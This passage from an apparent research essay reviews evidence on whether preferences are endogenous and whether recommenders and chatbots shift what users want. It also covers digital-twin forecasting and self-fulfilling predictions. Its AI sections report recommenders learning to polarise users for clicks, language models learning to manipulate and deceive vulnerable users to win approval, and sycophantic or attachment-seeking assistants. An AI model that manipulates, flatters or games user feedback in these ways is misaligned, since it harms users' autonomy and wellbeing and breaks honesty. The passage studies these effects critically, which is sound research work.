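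The experiment shows that behaviour can be a misleading measure of what someone wants. A service that tried to maximise minutes of use would count all 153 minutes as a success, although by the model's estimate people would have planned to avoid nearly a third of them. Calling those minutes a loss assumes that a person's plan should count for more than her choice at the time. Participants who paid for limits seem to have agreed, but about 42% would not give up any money for them, and the case for following the plan is weaker for those people.

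Participants also foresaw how their habits would change but barely acted on this. They correctly predicted that the payments would reduce their use even after the payments had ended. Yet in the three weeks between hearing about the payments and becoming eligible, they cut their use by only about 5 minutes a day, 12% of what the model predicts for people who take full account of their habits. In this they were unlike the households in West Bengal that prepared for their reports. Becker and Murphy's assumption that people choose with their future habits in mind may therefore be reasonable for some habits and badly wrong for others. Where it is wrong, an engineer can't treat someone's choices as a considered judgment about who she wants to become.

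### From days to generations

These effects last much longer than most of those that psychologists have found in laboratories.

| What people rated or did | What influenced them | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Rated faces in a laboratory | Seeing a group's rating of each face once | Up to three days |
| Used phone apps | Three weeks of payments | Still present four to six weeks later |
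| Washed their hands with soap | Four months of tickets | Several months, then again the next winter |
| Bought grocery brands | Living in another region | More than 20 years for half of the remaining gap |
| Bought food in India | Food eaten in childhood | Two generations |
| Supported redistribution in Germany | Up to 45 years under Communism | At least 27 years |

Longer experience seems to produce more lasting change, but the comparison is rough because the studies also differ in what they measured and how much people cared about it. A few laboratory effects have also lasted for months, possibly years.

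Where the effects were long-lasting, people seem to have come to prefer what they were used to, whether or not they had chosen it. Parents decide most of what children eat, and East Germans did not choose their economic system. This supports the general claim that preferences are endogenous, but it is weaker evidence for Buchanan's more specific claim that people form them in the act of choosing. It also does not show that many small shifts from individual choices add up to a lasting taste.

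The field evidence also suggests that preferences form in regular ways. Economists can estimate how quickly a habit fades or how long migrants keep their old tastes, and a designer could include these rates in a model of how users will change. Such a model would predict groups better than individuals. It could forecast how much of their old brand a thousand migrants will buy in ten years, but not which of them will have switched. The German and handwashing results show that even the average rates can change over time or with the seasons.

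All these rates concern things that people could already buy, do or support. Atkin could estimate how long migrant families take to adopt their neighbours' diet because the neighbours were already eating it. A researcher in 1978 could have measured how slowly Americans changed their brand of coffee, but that would have helped little in predicting whether people would want a Walkman.

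## What deployed AI systems do to users' preferences

The phone-use experiment showed that people form habits around apps. It did not show whether the software that chooses what they see also changes what they want. Critics of recommender systems and chatbots often claim that these systems shift users' preferences, that the systems do so because the shift raises their objective, and that users would object if they knew. Any of these claims could be true without the others. Early research relied on simulations, in which the researchers decided how users change. Most experiments on real users are more recent.

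### Simulated users, 2020 to 2022

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that a recommender system judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by changing its audience so that people are easier to predict. Their simulated news service allows both. Whenever it recommends an article, the reader becomes more interested in that topic, and readers who dislike what they see use the service less.

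Readers' interests change in this simulation whichever way the recommender is trained. Krueger and colleagues tested whether the training method affects how much those interests change. In population-based training, 20 recommenders learn side by side, and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. This produced accurate recommenders sooner than ordinary training did, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. Both methods used accuracy as the measure of success.

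A simpler test helps explain the difference. At each step, a program can cooperate, which loses it half a point now but gains it a full point at the next step. Training is supposed to reward only the current step, so the program should learn never to cooperate, and under ordinary training it almost never did. But population-based training copies the programs that are scoring well, including those benefiting from earlier cooperation. With large populations, cooperation often spread. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another program received the benefit of its cooperation. This worked in the simple test but not in the simulated news service.

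Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a service that makes 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. If the service shows her only left-wing articles, it can expect 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles were enough to raise her chance of clicking on left-wing ones to 75%, the service could expect about 17 clicks by showing those eight first and then 22 left-wing articles.

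The recommender learned a plan of this kind. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side a user was on and the second quarter showing mostly articles from the other side. In the second half it showed articles from the user's own side, which the user now clicked on more often. It left centrists alone because its recommendations could not change them. Polarising users gained the recommender little, since a simpler program earned about as many clicks by recommending at random for ten steps and then staying with the most successful source.

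*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) bases its simulated users on the theory of chosen preferences described earlier, so they drift towards tastes they expect the service to satisfy. The simulation also makes users with certain tastes more predictable, which gives the recommender an incentive to move everyone towards those tastes. The paper scores each recommender by the tastes users had at the time, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

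| What the recommender optimises | Score by current tastes | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| The whole session | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| The next choice, with a penalty for shifts | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| The whole session, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that optimised the whole session scored highest when judged by the tastes it had helped to produce and lowest by the other two standards. The penalty, which added those two standards to its objective, made it shift users' preferences much less but also cut engagement by 30%. The paper calls this loss "slight", though a company that sells advertising might disagree.

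Carroll and colleagues also tested whether a company could foresee such shifts by training a model on past choices. Their model correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But when they used the model to train an unpenalised recommender, it gave that recommender a combined score of 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. A company relying on such a model could identify the worse of two systems but still underestimate how bad it was.

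These simulations show that a learning system can exploit a way of changing people's preferences, but they cannot show that such a way exists in real people, because the researchers built it into the simulated users. The researchers' assumptions also conflict. Krueger and colleagues assume that a left-wing reader who sees a right-wing article becomes more interested in right-wing articles, while Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that she becomes more interested in left-wing ones. A strategy that worked on one set of simulated users would fail on the other.

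### What people click on and what they say they want

In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, reposting or lingering on a post for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. For each of 806 American users, they collected the top ten posts from the ranked feed and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. They then mixed the posts together and asked the user about each one.

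Twitter users wanted to see the posts in their ranked feed slightly more than the latest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted to see the ranked political posts less than the latest political posts, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked political posts were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

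So people's engagement differs from what they say they want, but this is not evidence that either has changed. Milli and colleagues questioned each person about one set of posts at one time, and did not assign anyone to use a particular feed. We also can't tell from the gap which measure is closer to a person's real preference. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note that people may answer dishonestly or be swayed by the wording of a question. They also cite a formal result that an observer cannot infer both what someone prefers and how rationally she pursues it from behaviour alone, and has to assume something about one to infer the other.

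In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap in broader values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. They asked 715 American X users about their own values in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two orderings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

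The values in posts from accounts people followed correlated with people's own values at 0.30. Among those posts, the values the algorithm promoted correlated with people's own values at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. Users did not fully notice the mismatch. On average, members of both parties thought the algorithm promoted values somewhat like their own.

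Replies may explain part of this. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats' replies went slightly more often to posts that did not. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so someone who argues with a post may be shown more similar posts. The evidence is thin, since it comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and replies were only 6.8% of engagement. If this explanation is right, the algorithm can promote posts people dislike without changing their values, because it counts arguing with a post as a sign of interest.

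### Experiments that change the feed

To find out whether a feed changes people, researchers have to vary it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this with 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023, paying them to use either the ranked feed or a chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Because 24% of participants already used the chronological feed, the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

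Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. But the algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, how hostile they felt towards the other party, or how satisfied they were with life.

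Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect. Views on policy and current events changed by 0.017 standard deviations and engagement fell slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. The ranked feed had led newcomers to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they went back to the chronological feed, and Gauthier and colleagues think this is why the effect persisted. By the end, the newcomers' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

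The list of accounts people follow is the closest thing these experiments measured to a lasting change in what people choose. But an account stays on the list until its follower removes it, so people may keep following accounts out of inertia rather than because they still like them. The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from those who had kept the default, for example by being easier to influence. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the difference between switching on and switching off, but personality could still explain it.

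The explanation based on followed accounts would also make sense of an earlier null result. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. This lowered engagement and substantially changed the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. The experiment only switched the algorithm off, and its participants may already have followed accounts that the ranked feeds had recommended to them.

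Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) also found little effect from recommendations on a site built to look like YouTube. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, they report four experiments with 8,883 people, using real videos about gun control and the minimum wage. In three experiments, participants saw an opening video and then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four shared the political slant of the video they had just watched, while for others the recommendations were evenly balanced. The fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of videos that either became more extreme or did not.

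The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but their attitudes to the two policies, the other party and the media hardly changed. Even the change in viewing need not mean that anyone's preferences changed, because a person who picked videos at random would choose one with the same slant 75% of the time from the slanted menu and 50% of the time from the balanced one.

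Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the experiments cannot rule out slower effects or effects on a few susceptible people. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), adds that academic experiments of a practical size cannot detect very small effects. The opening video did affect moderates, however, so attitudes were not completely fixed. The results count against the idea that YouTube's recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of people.

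### Chat assistants and companions

A chat assistant responds to one person at a time, so it could influence her more directly than a feed could. She may also come to want the assistant for its own sake. *Constructive Alignment* mentions people who come to depend on AI therapists and AI romantic partners as their main source of emotional support.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else. The experiment shows that training on users' approval can produce such behaviour, but not whether it occurs in any company's assistant.

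In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025), people discussed personal conflicts with an AI model. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers more highly, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The study measured beliefs and intentions after brief contact, so it doesn't show whether flattery had a lasting effect on what people want.

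Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied longer contact in randomised trials with 3,532 people (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it tried to build a relationship with the user, and measured how much people liked the assistant separately from how attached they became to it. Moderately relationship-seeking models were the most appealing and produced the most attachment. Over repeated conversations, the appeal faded but signs of attachment persisted. Extensive use had no discernible benefit for people's psychological or social health.

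This pattern resembles Stigler and Becker's account of harmful addiction, in which someone keeps seeking something that gives her less and less. It is also the most direct evidence here that an AI system can create a want, because the researchers varied the assistant at random and measured people's wish for its company. But they set the model's behaviour themselves, so the trials don't show that a commercial assistant would learn to behave the same way.

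*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, in which participants who used a chatbot more also reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round.

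*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest analysis of everyday conversations, examines 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort people's beliefs, lead them to value judgments that are not really their own, or get them to act against their values. For example, an assistant might declare someone's partner to be in the wrong and write the message that ends the relationship. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and the risk grew over time. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for these effects. The analysis identifies risk from the text of the conversations, so it cannot measure how much anyone's values changed.

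### Have preferences shifted?

The X experiment is the best evidence that a deployed recommender system changes preferences. Participants ordered policy areas by priority, which is a preference in the ordinary economic sense, and switching from the chronological feed to the ranked feed made their priorities more conservative by 0.11 standard deviations. The average person who switched ended up with more conservative priorities than about 54% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Part of this shift could reflect a change in beliefs, since someone who comes to believe that crime is rising has a reason to give it higher priority even if she cares no more about crime than before.

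The null results limit how large and general such effects could be. Seven weeks on X did not change party loyalty, and a short session of slanted videos barely changed opinions about two policies. But these experiments concern politics, where many people already have firm views and hear about the issues from other sources. They did not measure tastes in music, food or clothes. A music service might be able to change what Mira likes to hear more easily than a social network could change how she votes.

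### Did the objective cause the shift?

Even if X's algorithm did make some users more conservative, it may not have done so because changing their views improved its score on its objective. It may have promoted conservative posts because they attracted engagement at the time, and changed readers' views as a by-product. Or the platform's owner may have wanted more conservative content for political reasons. Gauthier and colleagues note that a feed's effects depend on the owner's preferences, although an earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content under different ownership.

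In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender that optimised only the next choice shifted users' preferences even though it was not rewarded for changing what they would want later. Their tastes moved in the same direction as under the recommender that optimised the whole session, though not as far.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits its influence on users if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. Researchers can simulate such a world to test for this. On a real platform they would have to look for indirect signs, such as a system that accepts fewer clicks at first and gains more after users have changed. The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation did this when it showed right-wing articles to left-wing users.

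The experiment on X found no such sacrifice, but was not designed to look for one. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological feed, which a system optimising immediate engagement would also produce. The algorithm predicts engagement with each post, which also makes long-term steering less likely. But Milli and colleagues mention that platforms test different versions of their algorithms and look for those that keep users coming back. This process partly resembles population-based training, because the company keeps whatever works over a longer period. If one version retained users by changing what they wanted, the company could choose it without knowing why it worked. Optimising for retention could plausibly change users' preferences in this way, although nobody has shown that it has done so on any platform.

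In the Williams experiment, training chat assistants on approval from simulated users caused them to learn manipulation, because manipulation earned more approval. Real users gave higher ratings to risky conversations with Claude, which suggests that their approval could create a similar incentive. Whether it does depends on how a developer uses those ratings in training and what else the training rewards.

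### Would users object?

People can object to a new preference or to the way they acquired it. Franklin and colleagues therefore distinguish meta-preferences, which concern the preferences themselves, from "preference-change preferences", which concern how preferences form. A user of X might be content with her new opinion of Zelensky and still object that a formula for predicting replies led her to it. On the account of autonomy that Franklin and colleagues discuss, learning and deliberate self-improvement are acceptable, while manipulation and induced addiction are not. One reason is that people who don't know how they came to want something cannot properly understand why they want it.

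There is some evidence of discontent with feeds. Users in the Twitter study wanted the political posts in their ranked feed less than the latest posts from accounts they followed. Milli and colleagues also cite a survey in which American adults believed that social media platforms amplify negative and hostile content but should not. But these are objections to what platforms show people, and someone can dislike a hostile post without thinking it has changed her.

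Other behaviour suggests that users approve of these systems. Three quarters of the participants in the X experiment had been using the ranked feed, although the chronological feed was available. This is weak evidence of approval, because the ranked feed was the default. People in the flattery experiments rated the flattering model more highly, but they may not have known how it was affecting their judgment. Users of X overestimated how well its algorithm matched their values, so their satisfaction may rest partly on a mistake.

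The published results of the X experiment do not show whether people minded becoming more conservative. Asking them afterwards would not be enough, because the change itself might have led them to approve of it, as with converted Bob. Researchers could instead tell people in advance how a feed is likely to affect their views, ask whether they would accept that, and compare their answers with what they say after using the feed. This would at least show how often people's answers differ before and after the change.

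### Remedies that researchers have tried

The most direct remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues tested this on the roughly 20 posts each participant had judged. They scored each post 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not want it, then made a new feed from the ten highest-scoring posts. The new feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility between political groups than Twitter's ranked feed.

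The improvement was one-sided. Partisanship fell mainly because the feed contained fewer posts from the reader's political opponents, and hostility fell because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and readers felt no differently about either group than they did after Twitter's ranking. People's considered preferences, like their clicks, can therefore favour posts that agree with them. When Milli and colleagues instead broke ties in favour of posts without hostility towards the other side, they greatly reduced such hostility without showing people more posts from their own side.

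Nobody used these feeds. The researchers rearranged posts that people had already judged, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of those posts. A platform would have millions of posts to choose from, possibly including civil posts by political opponents that readers would welcome. It would also have to use a small number of survey answers to predict what people want. According to Franklin and colleagues, companies have largely dropped recommender systems based on ratings because they predict behaviour less well than systems based on what users do. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that platforms have a commercial reason to rely on engagement, because they earn money by keeping people's attention and showing them advertisements.

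Gauthier and colleagues describe an independent study in which a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X's ranked feed as people used it. This changed how people felt about the other party, which switching X's algorithm on or off had not done. The method is a promising remedy and further evidence that ranking can influence people. But the study's researchers decided which attitudes to demote, so a platform that adopted their method would be applying a judgment about what is good for users or for democracy, not just serving each user's existing preferences.

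In an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, Liu and colleagues found that nudges could increase consumption of balanced news, but they detected no effect on users' attitudes. That may be enough for someone who just wants a more balanced diet of news, but it is disappointing for someone hoping to undo the influence of earlier recommendations, as is the finding that switching off X's algorithm did not reverse people's views. If followed accounts do carry the algorithm's influence forward, a better test would be to change the feed and help people review whom they follow at the same time.

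Remedies for chat assistants are at an earlier stage. Williams and colleagues tried adding more safety training and using other language models to filter manipulative answers out of the training data. Both approaches helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. These tests again used simulated users, so they are weak evidence of whether the same safeguards would change what real people come to want.

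## Tests of whether models can predict what people will come to want

Experiments on simulated users are informative only if the simulations behave like people. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by building models of particular individuals, which they call digital twins. They usually give a language model a long record of what someone has said about herself, then ask it to answer new questions as she would.

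A digital twin of Mira might predict which of two albums she prefers today. Predicting how much she will like folk next year is harder, because her taste may change. It is harder still to predict that she will want a kind of music nobody has made yet. Most of the evidence is about present preferences, so it does not directly test the claim that nobody can know in advance what people will want.

### What the scores measure

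People do not always answer the same question the same way twice, so researchers often compare a twin's accuracy with how consistently the person repeats her own answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI interviewer to question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The first version of the research became known for a score of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the twins reproduced participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later, so the score does not mean that 85% of the twins' answers were right.

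A revised version, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, gives the raw figures. Twins based on both interviews and survey answers matched 72.8% of participants' answers, while participants matched 79.5% of their own, which gives the twins a relative score of 92%. But giving the most common answer to every question would match 59.3%, for a relative score of 75%. The twins based on both sources closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and participants' own consistency, while twins based only on demographics closed about 5%.

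Retest consistency is a useful benchmark for a model's accuracy, but a model can exceed it. Suppose Mira gives her considered answer to a yes-or-no question nine times out of ten. Her answers on two occasions will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicted her considered answer would be right 90% of the time. A two-week retest also shows little about how consistent she will be over a year.

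A model can also be accurate on average but fail to tell people apart. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, give the example of two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time. So is a model that predicts 3 and 5, but it correctly identifies who has the stronger feeling. Correlation across people measures this difference. A company deciding which customers to offer a folk album needs predicted ratings that correlate highly with the real ones, even if all the predictions are slightly too high.

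A model may also score well because its training data included the test. The twins built by Peng and colleagues reproduced people's tendency to stick with a preselected option in a well-known experiment, but not in a newly designed one. A test of future wants therefore needs options that could not have appeared in the model's training data.

### Predicting present preferences

Peng and colleagues ran the broadest test of digital twins. They used Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 people's answers to 500 questions, and invited the same people to take part in 19 new preregistered studies, of whom 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job. In the accuracy scores below, a prediction that is one point off on a seven-point scale scores 83%.

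| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing, with the model's own predictions | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The detailed answers hardly improved accuracy over demographics, but they did help the model tell people apart. The twins' answers also varied less than the real participants' answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation from any setup was 0.232.

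Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar pattern with other models. Accuracy on the original Twin-2K-500 test questions was between 68% and 72%, but most correlations for individual questions were below 0.30.

The revised results of Park and colleagues are more encouraging. Their best twins agreed with the person they represented 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time, so they captured something individual. Twins based on demographics agreed more with the generic simulation than with the person. The newer model may explain part of the improvement, but the answers were also easier to infer from the material the twins had. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family, and the interviews covered many of the same subjects. Park and colleagues removed overlapping questions, yet they estimate that the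 interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

The twins were much worse at predicting behaviour with real stakes than at predicting what people would say about society. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins, which drew on two-hour interviews about participants' lives, missed people's choices by an average of 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, so the interviews did not improve the predictions. When participants played again two weeks later, their own choices differed from their first ones by 0.21.

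Companies may not need special interviews to build twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports roughly comparable accuracy for twins built from an existing German household panel. Any firm with years of customer records could try the same method, although the panel did not test the brand choices that such a firm would care about most.

### Predicting how preferences will change

Old information about a person becomes less useful. *WASP* (2026) tested how well a language model could predict users' responses from samples of different parts of their histories. In both datasets, a user's latest material gave the best predictions and her oldest gave the worst, though still better than somebody else's material. The oldest material provided about half the benefit of the latest in one dataset and less than a tenth in the other. This is good evidence that something about the users had changed,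 but it could have been their circumstances or writing style rather than their preferences. It also doesn't show that the model could have forecast the change.

To measure change more directly, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, asked 160 people to rate 52 everyday preferences seven times over 13 weeks. Participants also named an experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. After 17.5% of the experiences that went ahead, two to five of those six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This figure does not isolate the effect of the experiences, because it includes no comparison with plans that fell through, and careless answers can also shift ratings. Most participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so they may not represent people in general.

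Li and colleagues used this rate of change to generate six-month conversations between simulated users and an assistant. In one, a user who liked comforting stories starts to prefer practical steps after a fire at her restaurant. She mentions the fire but not the new preference, and a model then has to choose which of five replies suits her now. All 25 models in the main test chose the reply that matched the outdated preference more often than they would have if their mistakes had been spread evenly across the wrong replies. The best model answered 52.8% of the questions correctly.

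Newer models had trouble too. Given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 27% of 200 questions about changed preferences, and Gemini 4 Argon 58%. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points respectively, so the models often failed to infer a change that they could use once the user stated it. But Li and colleagues kept only questions that five other models got wrong without the history, so these scores understate how well the models would do on ordinary questions. A language model also decided what each simulated user would come to prefer. When three people read a sample of 60 cases, a majority chose the intended preference in 87% of them, so most of the changes were reasonable inferences, but this does not show that a real restaurant owner would change in the same way.

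Zhang and Ma tested twins on surveys from different stages of the COVID-19 pandemic, giving the models dates, background or recent events. The models usually recognised this information, but it barely changed their accuracy.

The strongest test of forecasting how real people change concerns economic confidence, which is closer to a belief than a taste. For *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,034 American adults three times between September and November 2026. In a preregistered test, their simulation, ConsumerSim, used only each person's first answers and public news to predict how confidence would change over eight weeks that included the midterm elections and a fall in share prices.

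The predictions were much better for groups than for individuals. Lin and colleagues compared 14 pairs of groups, such as people who owned shares and people who did not, and the predicted and actual changes in the gaps between them correlated at 0.93. Without the three comparisons between political parties, the correlation was 0.77. For individuals, the correlation was only 0.089 after adjusting for their initial confidence, so the predictions explained less than 1% of the remaining variation in how people changed. This was still better than chance, since randomly swapping predictions between people with similar initial confidence almost never produced as high a correlation. Some of the unexplained variation must be noise that no forecaster could predict.

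ConsumerSim received the news released before each later survey, which was an important advantage. So it only had to predict how people would respond to the election and the fall in share prices, without having to foresee those events in September. A service predicting Mira's taste a year ahead would also have to forecast the new friends and new bands that might change it.

Forecasts about populations can be accurate even without a model of any individual. In *Predictable Drifts in Collective Cultural Attention*, Weile and Sekara (2025) analysed 136 million loans from Danish public libraries. They measured how much the distribution of loans changed between months on a scale from 0, when every book keeps its share, to 1, when people borrow entirely different books. Predicting that the change between any two months would equal the change between the same months a year earlier gave an average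 error below 10%.

This rule cannot predict which books will gain or lose readers. Only 14% of the 100 books that contributed most to one month's change were among the top 100 contributors the next month. A library could use the rule to decide how often to update its recommendation software, but not to decide which novels to order.

### Predicting demand for something new

Companies usually test a new product by describing it to people and asking whether they would buy it. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could replace those people. It used 57 surveys about personal care products, with a total of 9,300 responses. The models played consumers with given traits, such as age and income, and wrote a short reply about each product. A program then converted each reply into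 a rating from 1 to 5 by comparing it with standard statements.

The simulated consumers reached 90% of the "maximum" correlation with average human ratings. To estimate this maximum, Maier and colleagues split each survey's respondents in half and measured how closely the two halves agreed across products. If the halves correlated at 0.80, for example, a model that correlated with people at 0.72 would score 90%. The researchers call this test–retest reliability, but nobody answered the survey twice, so it measures how well one group's ratings predict another's, not how stable anyone's preferences are.

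The result is impressive because the models had no training on the surveys, yet ranked products better than a conventional statistical model trained on half of them. But the products belonged to a familiar category, and the models predicted only what people said they would buy. The researchers work for a consulting firm and for Colgate-Palmolive, which have a commercial interest in the method. The Walkman's history suggests that such surveys are least reliable for unfamiliar products, so a model that perfectly imitated the survey could repeat its mistakes. *TwinStore* (2026) compares simulated shoppers with actual supermarket purchases, which are closer to real demand. But it takes the size of each shopping trip from the household's receipts, so it tests which products people choose but not whether a new one would lead them to buy more.

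Forecasting a hit also requires predicting how people will influence one another. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how often users would repost links on Twitter, using 852 million tweets from February 2015. Their best model explained 42% of the variance in the number of reposts when it used everything they knew before each tweet appeared, and 48% when they had complete information about the user and the content. Nearly all of this came from how often people had reposted the same user's earlier tweets. The content of the link alone explained less than 5%.

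Martin and colleagues then simulated a network of seven million users to test whether better data could remove the remaining error. In the simulation, each item had a fixed chance of spreading from one user to the next. When all items were equally likely to spread, a forecaster who knew that chance and the starting user exactly could explain about 93% of the variance in outcomes. When the likelihood varied by 15% around its average, the forecaster could explain only about 60%, probably because the more contagious items had larger and more variable results.

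These figures are not a general limit on prediction. The 2016 models classified links by website and broad topic, whereas a current language model could read the article and might judge its appeal better. The limit in the simulation also depends on treating each repost as random. As with Music Lab, someone who knew more about each user might predict some reposts that look random to an outsider. Still, the simulation shows that a good estimate of an item's appeal may not be enough to predict its success.

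Many apparently successful forecasts of hits use early signs of popularity. Martin and colleagues describe research that used web searches to predict film revenues and song rankings between a week and a month ahead, and note that a film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total earnings. Such a forecast can help a cinema decide how long to show a film, but because it relies on demand that people have already shown, a studio cannot use it to decide which film to make.

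Fashion forecasting has the same ambiguity. A retailer that projects next year's sales of wide trousers from this year's is predicting how an existing taste will change, not which new style people will want. None of these studies forecast demand for a new kind of product before it existed and then tracked whether people bought it, so they are not a good test of the argument's claim about options that nobody has listed.

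### When a forecast changes the outcome

A published forecast can also influence the trend it describes. Suppose a fashion magazine forecasts what share of shoppers will buy wide trousers this spring. Whatever the forecast, 20% of shoppers will buy them and 20% won't. The other 60% will buy them only if the forecast is at least 50%. If the magazine forecasts 20%, then 20% will buy them, and if it forecasts 80%, then 80% will. Both forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that each comes true if published. The magazine therefore can't choose between them on accuracy, and its choice affects how many people buy the trousers.

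Now suppose the undecided shoppers want to stand out, and buy the trousers only if the forecast is below half. A forecast of 20% leads 80% of shoppers to buy them, and a forecast of 80% leads only 20% to buy them. No published forecast can be right, although an unpublished one could be.

This failure depends on everyone switching at the same point. If the share of shoppers who buy instead falls steadily from 80% at a forecast of zero to 20% at a forecast of 100%, it equals 0.8 − 0.6*f*, where *f* is the forecast, and a forecast of 50% is correct. More generally, if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast must match the outcome it produces. This is because, on a graph of outcomes against forecasts, a continuous line that stays between 0 and 100% must meet the diagonal where the two are equal.

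So wants can be predictable even when forecasts influence them, but the forecaster has to know how people will respond to the forecast, and more than one forecast may be correct. A music service faces this problem even if it never publishes a prediction, because when it recommends folk to Mira, it acts on a forecast that she will like it. If she would come to love either folk or ambient music after hearing enough of it, either forecast could come true, so the service can't use accuracy to decide which taste to encourage.

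### What a decisive test would need

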